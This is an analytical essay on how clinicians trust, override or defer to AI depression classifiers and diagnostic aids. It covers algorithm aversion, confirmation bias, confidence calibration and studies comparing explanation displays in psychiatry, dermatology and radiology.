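Moon and colleagues looked at what psychiatrists think when a model contradicts a questionnaire. Their model, DepressLLM, reads a transcript of the two memories and gives a probability to every possible PHQ-9 score from 0 to 27. The probability of depression, P, is the sum for all scores at or above the cut-off, which they set at 5 for this analysis instead of the usual 10. A second number measures how far P is from an even chance:

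model score = 2 × |P − 0.5|

A model score of 0.95 therefore means that P is at least 0.975 or at most 0.025. The driver's 0.65 would get only 0.30.

The model's score was at least 0.95 for about 85 of the 740 people tested, and 93% of those classifications agreed with the PHQ-9. For a review by two psychiatrists, Moon and colleagues used a version of the model that also writes a short explanation. The psychiatrists examined 16 cases in which this version's score was at least 0.95 but its classification contradicted the PHQ-9.

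| Model's output | Cases | Both psychiatrists sided with the model | Psychiatrists disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Not depressed | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two psychiatrists never both agreed with the questionnaire. One participant described crying a lot when alone, not feeling like moving and wanting to die, but scored 2 on the PHQ-9. One psychiatrist judged the depression moderate and the other severe, and their comments suggest that the person was too resigned to report it ("Isn't everyone like this?"). In other participants, they suspected poor awareness of mood, or distress that showed up as physical complaints. So an output that looks wrong may be right, and some of the errors counted in a published accuracy figure may be errors in the training labels.

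In a less convincing case, a woman who had lost her son fifteen years earlier scored 2 on the PHQ-9, and the model predicted 10. Both psychiatrists judged her depressed, but they commented that anyone would use distressing words about a dead son and that the model had given those words too much weight. A classifier could make the same mistake with the bus driver, whose mother died seven weeks ago. In four of the ten cases that both psychiatrists judged depressed, they commented that the model's score should have been lower.

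The cut-off of 5 also matters, because six of the 16 people had a PHQ-9 total of 4 or 5, and a one-point change would have moved them across it. Psychiatrists could also side with the model fairly easily, because "mild" counted as depressed. At least one psychiatrist chose "mild" in six of those ten cases.

The psychiatrists reviewed only cases where the model contradicted the PHQ-9, so 12 out of 16 is not the model's accuracy rate, nor does it show how often they would have rejected its output when it matched the questionnaire. They also judged from the same transcripts as the model, which describe a painful memory, possibly decades old, while the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks. If a story of childhood violence leads both the model and a reader to label someone depressed, they can agree and both be wrong about how the person is now.

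The psychiatrists commented on the model's explanations, but the paper doesn't state whether they read them before making up their minds. The explanation for the bereaved mother describes persistent sadness and a sense of emptiness, and someone who reads it first may well find both in the transcript. If the psychiatrists saw the explanations first, their agreement partly measures how persuasive the explanations were. Both psychiatrists also helped design the study and write the paper. Judgments from outside psychiatrists who assessed a mix of cases the model got right and wrong, before seeing any of its output, would be much better evidence.

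In the four remaining cases, one psychiatrist saw depression every time and the other never did, so whether an output looks wrong seems to depend on the clinician. When one of these participants described panic attacks and past hopelessness, one psychiatrist called the depression severe, while the other called the person normal and said the model had treated old symptoms as current. Their kappa over the 16 cases comes to 0.38, still "questionable" on the DSM-5 field trials' scale, though 16 hand-picked cases give only a rough figure.

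### Losing trust in the whole system

A clinician who sees an output like P8's can discount the system from then on, ignore it for this patient only, or reopen the assessment. No study has counted how often clinicians respond to a depression probability in each of these ways.

The best-known evidence for the first reaction comes from forecasting experiments. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people at a university laboratory use business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

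The model predicted the results much better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. But people who had watched it were less likely to choose it. They rated their confidence in its predictions at about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Yet as a group, they were less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. An online replication with 1,036 people found the same effect, even though the model's errors were only about half as large as the participants' own. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another person's predictions, so pride can't fully explain it.

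These experiments don't show what a single error does, because participants saw 10 or 15 predictions. They also saw the right answers, which P8 never did, and a conflict should cost a system less trust than a confirmed error. Suppose a clinician thinks a classifier is equally likely to be good (right for 85% of patients) or poor (right for 60%). After one confirmed error, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 27%:

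0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40) ≈ 0.27

But suppose she knows only that the output conflicts with her own judgement, which is right for 80% of patients. A conflict arises when exactly one of them is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, that happens with 29% of patients for the good classifier and 44% for the poor one. The chance that the classifier is good then falls only to 40%:

0.29 / (0.29 + 0.44) ≈ 0.40

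Later research has found weaker and less consistent aversion than the 2015 results might suggest, though much of it measures a general preference for humans rather than reactions to errors. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. At that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to an AI about 56% of the time. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people rated answers to economic questions.

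MIT Sloan (2025) summarises another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Many clinicians would say assessing depression does call for it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also cites earlier findings that experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people are.

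But rejecting an algorithm can be rational. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some researchers call a rejection algorithm aversion only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a looser measure, counting every rejection of correct advice, which occurred about 45% of the time both among the general public and at West Point, the US military academy. By the stricter definition, a clinician who ignores Feng's classifier isn't averse to algorithms, because nobody has shown that it judges depression better than a clinician does.

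People who expect a computer to be perfect tend to treat any error as proof that it is unfit for the job, according to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which telling users why a system makes certain errors could limit the loss of trust. P8 might have found the number less strange if she had known that it covered 21 utterances.

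### Doubting one output, or looking again

Neither P8 nor the Danish psychologist who disagreed with some of PrISM's reasoning dismissed the system. That is sensible when an output looks wrong for a reason specific to the case, such as a patient's heavy cold. If the cause will recur, as with a regional accent that the classifier handles badly, the clinician should remember it for the next patient from the same area.

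The most useful response is to reassess the patient, as the Danish psychologists did when PrISM's output led them to a phobia they had missed. But this takes time in a clinic. Feng's classifier would flag about half of a group like the DAIC-WOZ speakers, and a clinician who reopened the assessment whenever she disagreed would soon run late. It makes more sense to start with questions that could change the result. For the driver, asking whether he would still enjoy fishing if he had the energy is more useful than listening to his voice again.

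### Believing only the outputs that fit

Some clinicians judge a system by whether its outputs match their own views. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians, 20 developers, 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers about tools that infer a person's state from phones, wearables, voice and similar data. Six of the clinicians said they would trust outputs that fitted their existing beliefs and experience. Eight wanted outputs to agree with other sources they trusted, such as the DSM or respected colleagues.

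Rai calls this kind of agreement a dominant factor in trust, which slightly overstates the evidence. Clinicians mentioned the two kinds of agreement 14 times and evidence of sound training and validation 12 times (some people may be in more than one count). The interviews also recorded what people said they would trust, and nobody tested whether they actually trusted it.

Rai acknowledges that checking an output against one's own impression is reasonable when a tool is unproven. If a classifier gave a patient with no symptoms a 0.95 probability of depression, a clinician would be right to doubt it. The danger of this check is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports an existing belief and discount evidence that doesn't.

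Suppose a clinician is right about 80 of 100 patients and a classifier about 75, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 65 patients and disagree on 35. Among those 35, the clinician is right about 20 and the classifier about 15. If she believes the classifier only when it agrees with her, she will get the same 80 patients right as she would have without it, because she rejects its output for all 15 patients it could have helped her with. If she defers to it whenever they disagree, she will get only 75 right. To benefit, she needs to tell the 15 from the 20, which means reassessing the patients they disagree on.

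Judging the classifier by agreement also makes it seem less accurate than it is. This clinician would think it was right about 65% of patients, when the true figure is 75%. A clinician who is right about only 60% of patients would agree with it on 55%, and so would rate it even lower. The clinicians who most need help would therefore have the lowest opinion of the classifier.

Rai sees a paradox here, because developers build these tools to find patterns people overlook, but users distrust patterns they can't recognise. Speech classifiers are an extreme case, since their main selling point is detecting what a listener can't.

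An output can also change patients' answers. One adolescent described the possible effect to Rai's team: "It wasn't there before, but now I'm thinking about it." If the clinician mentions the 0.65 to the driver and he then says perhaps he has been feeling low, his answer is no longer independent of the classifier. It would be better to ask about his mood first.

### The broken leg

Clinicians sometimes have an excellent reason to override a classifier's probability. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, so a sensible person would disregard its prediction.

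The override works because the fact is certain, practically settles the matter and was unavailable to the formula. The driver's sleepless fortnight at thirty could be such a fact. If the clinician establishes that it was a manic episode, and that no drug or illness caused it, criterion E rules out major depressive disorder whatever the classifier's output. The happy story that P8 heard is not comparable to the broken leg, because depressed people tell happy stories too and this one was in the recording that the model had analysed.

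Meehl didn't intend the example to justify overruling formulas in general. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, his 1954 book reviewed 20 studies in which statistical predictions outperformed human ones. They also cite a later meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, which found an average advantage of 10% for statistical predictions. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

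For example, suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. A clinician spots five real broken-leg cases and corrects the model on all five. But she also overrides it for 15 other patients who seem exceptional to her, and the model was right about 12 of them. Her 20 overrides fix eight errors and introduce 12 new ones, so the number of correct classifications falls from 80 to 76. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician picks out.

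Research on business and economic forecasting gives the argument some support. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes studies in which people made statistical forecasts worse by adjusting them, apparently because they saw patterns in random noise. Other researchers dispute that explanation and blame optimism and small changes that people make to feel the forecast is theirs. Forbidding all changes might backfire, because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

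The argument against overriding assumes that the formula is better than the clinician in ordinary cases. The evidence doesn't yet support that assumption for depression classifiers, and in Langley's study the clinicians did better than the model. A clinician who finds a few too many exceptions to such a tool's output does little harm. If a classifier did beat clinicians at predicting careful DSM-5 diagnoses, the argument would apply in full. A clinic could then test its own staff by recording every override and checking, after a fuller assessment, whether the model was wrong in more than half of those cases.

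## Does the output make clinicians more confident, and with good reason?

Clinicians tend to feel surer of a decision when an AI supports it, but the added confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. In the experiments that measured both confidence and accuracy, confidence stayed level or rose slightly even when the AI led people to wrong answers. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both while showing clinicians a probability for a psychiatric diagnosis. The nearest evidence comes from studies of autism referrals, ear infections and lung disease.

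### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers measure decision confidence by asking for it right after the decision. A percentage is the most useful answer, because they can compare it with how often the clinician was right:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of decisions that were right

Suppose a psychologist assesses ten patients, says she is 80% sure of each diagnosis, and is right about six. On these cases she is overconfident by 20 points, but ten cases are too few to judge her by, since someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run would get six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight.

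The average also doesn't show whether she knows which of her decisions are more likely to be wrong. If she reports 90% confidence for the six patients she gets right and 65% for the four she gets wrong, her average is still 80% and she is overconfident by 20 points, but her lower ratings now identify the patients she should see again.

Most studies measure confidence on worded scales rather than as a percentage. "Very confident" doesn't correspond to any percentage, so these studies can test whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy, but they can't measure how overconfident clinicians are. For depression, researchers also have to decide who was right, which is hard when two clinicians agree as poorly as they did in the DSM-5 field trials.

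In the survey by Navandi and colleagues, clinicians were more confident if they assessed depression more often (a correlation of 0.33) or had more experience (0.21). Navandi and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence predicted accuracy poorly, though practice may well make clinicians more accurate as well as more confident.

### An autism tool that raised confidence but not accuracy

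The closest mental health experiment to this question concerns autism, which clinicians also diagnose by DSM-5 criteria. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, recruited 21 people working or training in medicine, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Each participant read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation, with help from a tool called ADIS for two of the four.

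ADIS underlines sentences that seem to match a DSM-5 criterion for autism, counts the criteria and suggests a diagnosis. It calculates a probability for each match but doesn't show it, so we can't learn from the study how clinicians react to a number like 0.65. After each decision, participants rated their confidence, which the researchers scored as 0 (not confident), 1 (confident) or 2 (very confident).

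| Participants | ADIS | Right decisions | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | No | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0.70 |
| Trainees | Yes | 11 of 20 (55%) | 1.15 |
| Training completed | No | 15 of 22 (68%) | 1.45 |
| Training completed | Yes | 13 of 22 (59%) | 1.50 |
| Everyone | No | 28 of 42 (66.7%) | 1.09 |
| Everyone | Yes | 24 of 42 (57.1%) | 1.33 |

The rise in confidence from 1.09 to 1.33 had a p-value of .058, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The paper correctly calls it a "strong trend" in the results section, but wrongly describes participants as "significantly more confident" in the discussion. The fall in accuracy was not significant either.

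Nearly all of the extra confidence came from the trainees, who got two fewer decisions right with ADIS than without it. The test for a difference between the two groups was not significant, so this pattern is worth checking in a larger study. Fully trained clinicians were much more confident than trainees overall (1.48 compared with 0.92) but hardly more accurate (64% compared with 60%).

Leroy and colleagues had deliberately included two children for whom ADIS made the wrong suggestion:

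| ADIS suggestion | Trainees right | Fully trained clinicians right | Everyone right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 1.31 |
| Wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 (40.0%) | 1.40 |

Participants were about equally confident whether ADIS was right or wrong. When ADIS was wrong, the trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, with an average confidence of 1.25. The difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians was statistically significant (p = .031), but it is based on very few decisions.

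The two children may also have been harder to judge. For one of them, called River in the study, only three of six decisions were right without ADIS and two of six with it, even though the researchers had forgotten to remove a sentence from River's record stating that the child had autism.

In Leroy and colleagues' study, trainees were right 69% of the time when ADIS was right and 65% of the time without it. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that AI support can help inexperienced clinicians.

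### Wrong probabilities for ear infections

A larger experiment did show participants probabilities. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind them. The participants then saw the photographs again, each with an invented AI's probability for every diagnosis. The highest probability was for the right diagnosis in 18 photographs and for a wrong one in three.

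| AI's top diagnosis | Accuracy before | Accuracy with AI | Confidence before (1 to 6) | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 83% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Wrong | 41% | 25% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

(The paper's tally of individual decisions gives 78% instead of 83%, which is still a clear improvement.)

When the AI was wrong, participants became much less accurate but no less confident. They gave 322 right answers on the three photographs the AI got wrong before seeing its probabilities, and changed 174 of them to wrong ones afterwards. More encouragingly, they were less confident about these photographs than the others both before and after seeing the probabilities, so they seem to have recognised that these were difficult.

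No group saw the photographs twice without the AI, so some of the rise in confidence from 4.0 to 4.3 may come from a second look. By contrast, in Feng's small study of depression interviews, participants who saw a probability without an explanation were the least confident.

### Would a low probability reassure anyone?

Confidence may also depend on which answer the AI gives. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 staff at two Danish emergency departments who use an AI to look for broken bones on X-rays. When the tool found a fracture, 54 felt more confident in their assessment. When it found none, 32 felt more confident in ruling one out, and 21 disagreed that it helped.

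Jul and colleagues find this surprising because developers usually design such tools to miss as few fractures as possible, even if that means more false alarms, which should make negative results more reliable than positive ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of the patients with a fracture and 90% of those without. It flags 180 patients with a fracture and 80 without, so 69% of its positive results are correct. Of its 740 negative results, 720 (97%) are correct.

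The staff may still have had good reasons for their answers. Clinicians can inspect the red box the tool draws around a suspected fracture, but a negative result gives them nothing to check. A clinician who suspects a fracture after examining a swollen wrist also starts from a probability much higher than 20%. The survey didn't measure whether the added confidence was justified. In a separate comparison, the hospital's daily reviews of X-rays led to treatment changes about as often after the tool arrived as before.

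A low depression probability would probably reassure clinicians even less, and they would be right, given the accuracy of current classifiers. The classifier in Feng's study detects roughly 80% of depressed people and correctly clears roughly 60% of the others. If a clinician thinks there is a 70% chance that the bus driver is depressed, a negative output from a classifier like this should lower her estimate to no less than 44%, which is still far too high to send him home without further questions. In a general practice where 10% of patients are depressed, the same output lowers the chance to under 4%, but a clinician who had seen no sign of depression wouldn't have been very worried before seeing the output.

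No study has tested this with depression. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists lowered their estimates when an AI gave a probability close to zero, so clinicians don't always dismiss a low number.

### When the AI confirms or contradicts a diagnosis

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, looked more closely at how agreement affects confidence. In their main experiment, 47 medical students and newly qualified doctors thought aloud while diagnosing a chronic lung disease from scans. Each diagnosed one patient without advice, one with correct advice from an AI and one with incorrect advice. The researchers had invented the advice but told participants it was 90% accurate.

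Accuracy was 77% without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. From what participants said aloud, the researchers also worked out what each one thought before dealing with the AI's answer:

| AI's advice | First view right | First view wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 (confirmed) | 8 (contradicted) |
| Wrong | 36 (contradicted) | 8 (confirmed) |

Jussupow and colleagues call the bottom right cell the worst case, because nothing alerts the doctor to the mistake. Participants were more confident when the AI confirmed their view than when it contradicted it, whether or not the advice was right.

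Confidence also varied with how participants dealt with a contradiction between their own view and the AI's. Those who gave up their own view because they trusted the AI more were the least confident, with an average rating of 1.81. One of them asked afterwards, "who's right now, me or the tool?" Participants who went back over both the scan and the AI's answer averaged 3.30. Those who merely found an excuse for the AI's mistake, such as a badly rendered image, were about as confident, averaging 3.34. The images had no such faults, and the same habit would have led these doctors to reject good advice just as confidently.

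In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists also trusted an AI's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and what kind, so it is closer to the bus driver's first appointment than reading a lung scan is.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, staff were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own earlier one, and gave it more weight (0.60, compared with 0.43 when it was further away). Some of this is sensible, since a figure close to one's own is easier to believe. The researchers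 analysed only final estimates that were wrong, which makes the AI's influence look more harmful than it was across all the images.

### When agreement is a good reason for confidence

It can be rational for a clinician to feel surer when a classifier agrees with her. In the previous section's example, the clinician is right for 80 of 100 patients, the classifier is right for 75, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 65 patients and are both right for 60 of those. When the classifier agrees with her, her chance of being right rises from 80% to 92%. When it disagrees, her chance falls to 57%, so she should feel less sure, even if she turns out to be right.

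By this reasoning, the doctors in the lung experiment responded sensibly to what the researchers had told them. Their first view was right in 70 of 86 trials with advice (81%). Agreement from an independent AI that was right 90% of the time would have raised that to about 97%. But the AI was right only about half the time, and when it agreed with the doctors, they were right in 34 of 42 trials (also 81%). The AI's agreement did not make their view more likely to be right, and any confidence they gained from it depended on a false accuracy figure. A clinician who sees a classifier's published accuracy has the same problem if the classifier performs worse on her own patients.

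Agreement is also weaker evidence when both opinions depend on the same answers from the patient. If the driver plays down his low mood in the interview and on the PHQ-9, he can mislead both the clinician and a model that uses the questionnaire. Suppose the classifier is still right about 75 patients but now repeats 15 of the clinician's 20 mistakes. They agree on 85 patients, and she is right about 70 of those, or 82%. That is only two percentage points above her original 80%, though the agreement may feel just as convincing as before.

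The clinician may also have seen the number before making her own judgment. In the extreme case, she always adopts the classifier's answer, so their agreement is no extra evidence that she is right. Some participants in the lung experiment did something similar when they saw the advice together with the scan, based their diagnosis on it and then felt that the AI had confirmed it.

Jussupow and colleagues ran a second version in which 21 other students and new doctors saw the AI's advice only after the scan and measurements. Fewer of them based their diagnosis on the advice, but more ignored it when it contradicted them. Experienced radiologists also ignored contradicting advice more often than novices did, even when it was right. When clinicians form an opinion first, their later agreement with the AI is more meaningful, but they can also become less willing to change their minds.

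These limits matter for a dispute about second opinions that Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues describe in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI as the second opinion unless it clearly disagrees with the physician, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. In Rosenbacke's earlier study of ear infections, as Rosbach and colleagues summarise it, two-thirds of all errors were cases where the AI had confirmed a physician's wrong diagnosis. Almost none of the physicians changed their minds in those cases.

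Kempt and Nagel's rule works less well the more mistakes the clinician and the AI share. If their mistakes are independent, the rule would send 35 of the 100 patients to a second clinician, including 15 of the 20 whom the first clinician misdiagnosed. If the AI repeats 15 of her mistakes, the rule would send only 15 patients, including just five of those she misdiagnosed. Jongsma and Sand's rule would have all 20 reassessed, but it requires a second assessment of every patient, and clinicians often disagree about depression.

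## Do explanations or a different display lead to better reliance?

Clinicians like some displays much more than others, but no display has consistently helped them reject wrong outputs. Researchers often don't test for this. A review cited in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* found that only three of 37 studies applying AI explanations to skin-cancer images examined the effect on people's performance or confidence. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. But average performance can hide over-reliance. If a clinician is right about 70 of 100 patients and an AI is right about 80, she would get ten more right by copying all of the AI's answers, even though 20 of them are wrong.

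Apart from Feng's pilot with ten students, nobody appears to have compared ways to display a depression probability. The experiments on behaviour come from skin disease, hospital medicine, radiology and puzzles given to students.

### Five displays of one result

Suppose a classifier has analysed the transcript of the bus driver's interview and given him 0.65. The screen could present that result in at least five ways:

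| Display | What the clinician sees (invented) |
|---|---|
| Probability alone | Probability of depression 0.65 |
| Probability with its uncertainty | 0.65, probably between 0.45 and 0.85 |
| Weighted features | "worn out" +0.12, "awake at four" +0.09, "not sad" −0.05 |
| Evidence under each DSM-5 symptom | Sleep: wakes at four. Energy: exhausted. Mood: denies sadness. Interest: stopped fishing, reason unknown. Suicidal thoughts: not discussed |
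| Text by a language model | "He shows early waking, fatigue and a loss of pleasure in hobbies, which is consistent with depression." |

The range lets the clinician see how firm the estimate is, as the violin plots did for Kelly's psychologists.

The word weights describe the model more than the patient. SHAP, a common method for calculating them, assigns each word its average influence on the output. The weights show the clinician that "worn out" raised the probability, but not whether the driver's tiredness counts towards a diagnosis. A classifier that analyses only sound has no words to weight, so Feng's participants saw a highlighted spectrogram instead.

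The list of symptoms uses terms the clinician already works with, and its gaps are questions she can ask.

The text is the easiest to read, but it wrongly presents a missing answer as a symptom. The driver hasn't said whether he would still enjoy fishing, and criterion A may depend on his answer. Often, the language model that writes the explanation isn't the model that made the prediction.

### What clinicians prefer

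The clearest data on which explanations experts prefer come from research on psychosis. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 943 interview transcripts to identify people at high risk of a psychotic disorder. Their software divides each transcript into 15 symptom areas, summarises each area and classifies the summaries. The researchers asked 28 experts, including psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants, to rate on a five-point scale how interpretable different explanations were.

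| Explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with a narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly disliked explanations built from single words, the standard SHAP displays. The four formats with full sentences scored within 0.24 points of each other, so it matters little which scored highest. Fong and colleagues developed the better-rated formats with clinicians, which probably helps explain why the experts found them closer to their own reasoning.

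The experts filled in a ten-minute questionnaire and made no decisions about patients, so we can't tell from their ratings whether any format helps people catch errors. One format might even make errors harder to catch. When the classifier labels someone high-risk, the software shows the sentence that contributed most to that label. A similar display for the driver might quote him on waking at four and leave out that he denies feeling sad.

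Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang, in *PIFU*, propose a way to score explanations that language models write about signs of depression and anxiety in social media posts. Twelve psychologists and psychiatrists rate 200 explanations for consistency, reliability and professionalism. All 200 are free text, so the study doesn't test whether clinicians would prefer a chart or a bare number.

The paper distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince clinicians, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be either without being the other. The researchers test faithfulness without using clinicians' opinions. They compare which features influence the classifier's output with and without the explanation, and they count the explanation as unfaithful if the difference is too large.

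The plausibility score has a problem, however:

plausibility = (1/C) × (Σ reliability ⊕ Σ professionalism) / Σ (reliability × professionalism)

C, the number of explanations per post, is two. The paper doesn't define ⊕. If it means ordinary addition, two explanations rated 5 on both scales score 0.2, and two rated 1 on both score 1.0. The most convincing explanations would then get the lowest scores, so the formula needs to be corrected or clarified before anyone uses it.

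### Does the interview contain the evidence?

A list of evidence under each symptom is only as good as the interview it is drawn from. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, examined 2,744 participant-symptom pairs to see whether the transcript contained enough evidence to judge the symptom. A remark counted only if it was about the participant, referred to the right period and was not taken back later. If the driver said that his daughter sleeps badly, or that he slept badly as a young man, neither remark would count.

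The evidence was absent or only partial for 82.8% of the pairs. Chinese psychiatric interviews contained sufficient evidence for 74.1% of pairs, but interviews from E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, did so for only 1.9%. A psychiatrist filling in a depression scale has to ask about each symptom, whereas a general interview about distress may never cover appetite.

The researchers then took 87 of the pairs and asked three language models whether the symptom was present in each. When asked directly, each model matched the recorded score in 52 pairs. But across the models and four ways of prompting them, 69.2% to 96.9% of the correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence in the transcript. A model can be right about a symptom nobody mentioned by predicting the most common answer, which is that the person doesn't have it.

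Those percentages probably overstate the problem. The rules set a strict standard for showing that a symptom is absent, and no pair in the final reference met it, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. Language models also did most of the judging, and another model had reformatted the English transcripts and may have lost details. But even when the recorded score indicated that the symptom was present, 76.0% of pairs lacked sufficient evidence, so the standard for absence can't fully explain the result.

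An accurate symptom list for an interview like those in E-DAIC would be mostly blank. The blanks would show the clinician that she shouldn't base a diagnosis on that interview, which a probability of 0.65 alone or a fluent paragraph would not.

### Do explanations expose a bad model?

One hope is that explanations will help clinicians notice and reject predictions that a model based on the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using models they had deliberately biased. Clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease were to have caused a patient's breathing failure. HealthDay News (2023) reports that each clinician saw nine written cases, including two without AI as a baseline. Six others included AI predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned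 clinicians to see these with or without explanations.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were systematically biased, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians could have used these details to spot the bias, but that the explanations did not help them recover from it.

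To benefit, a clinician has to notice the highlighted area, recognise that it is irrelevant and then discard the answer. Most of Feng's participants couldn't interpret the spectrogram, so they would have struggled to recognise that an area was irrelevant.

### Four displays for skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran a larger comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a harder set of images. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its probability. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

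These are the changes in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and probability | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

On average, every addition to the basic display made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The written explanation had the largest effect in both cases, and it did significantly more harm than the basic display when the AI was wrong (p = .035).

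Lay people still gained overall because the AI was right about 10 of their 12 images. If the effects stayed the same, the written explanation would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time. A classifier with the error rates of the one in Feng's study would be right for about 66% of people in a group like DAIC-WOZ, only slightly above that threshold, though nobody knows whether the effects would carry over to depression.

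Physicians gained an average of 25.8 points with the basic display and 17.7 with the written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT summary of the study, says clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but the difference between these averages could easily be due to chance (p = .27).

Wrong AI outputs barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians, noting that medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more.

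I think this conclusion is too strong. Before seeing the AI's output, physicians put the right disease first for only 11.5% of images. A physician who is already wrong loses no accuracy by copying another wrong answer, so steady accuracy can't show that physicians rejected the AI's mistakes. They also often didn't follow the AI when it was right. With its help, they put the right disease first for about 33% of images and listed it among their top three for about 60%, while the AI was correct for nearly 80%. Some of their resistance to wrong outputs may therefore be a general reluctance to follow the AI.

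The written explanation did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence in their decisions better match their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

### Evidence in favour of explanations

Some experiments have found that explanations improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues report that dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher when AI support included explanations than when it did not.

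The most encouraging result comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others had help from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = .040).

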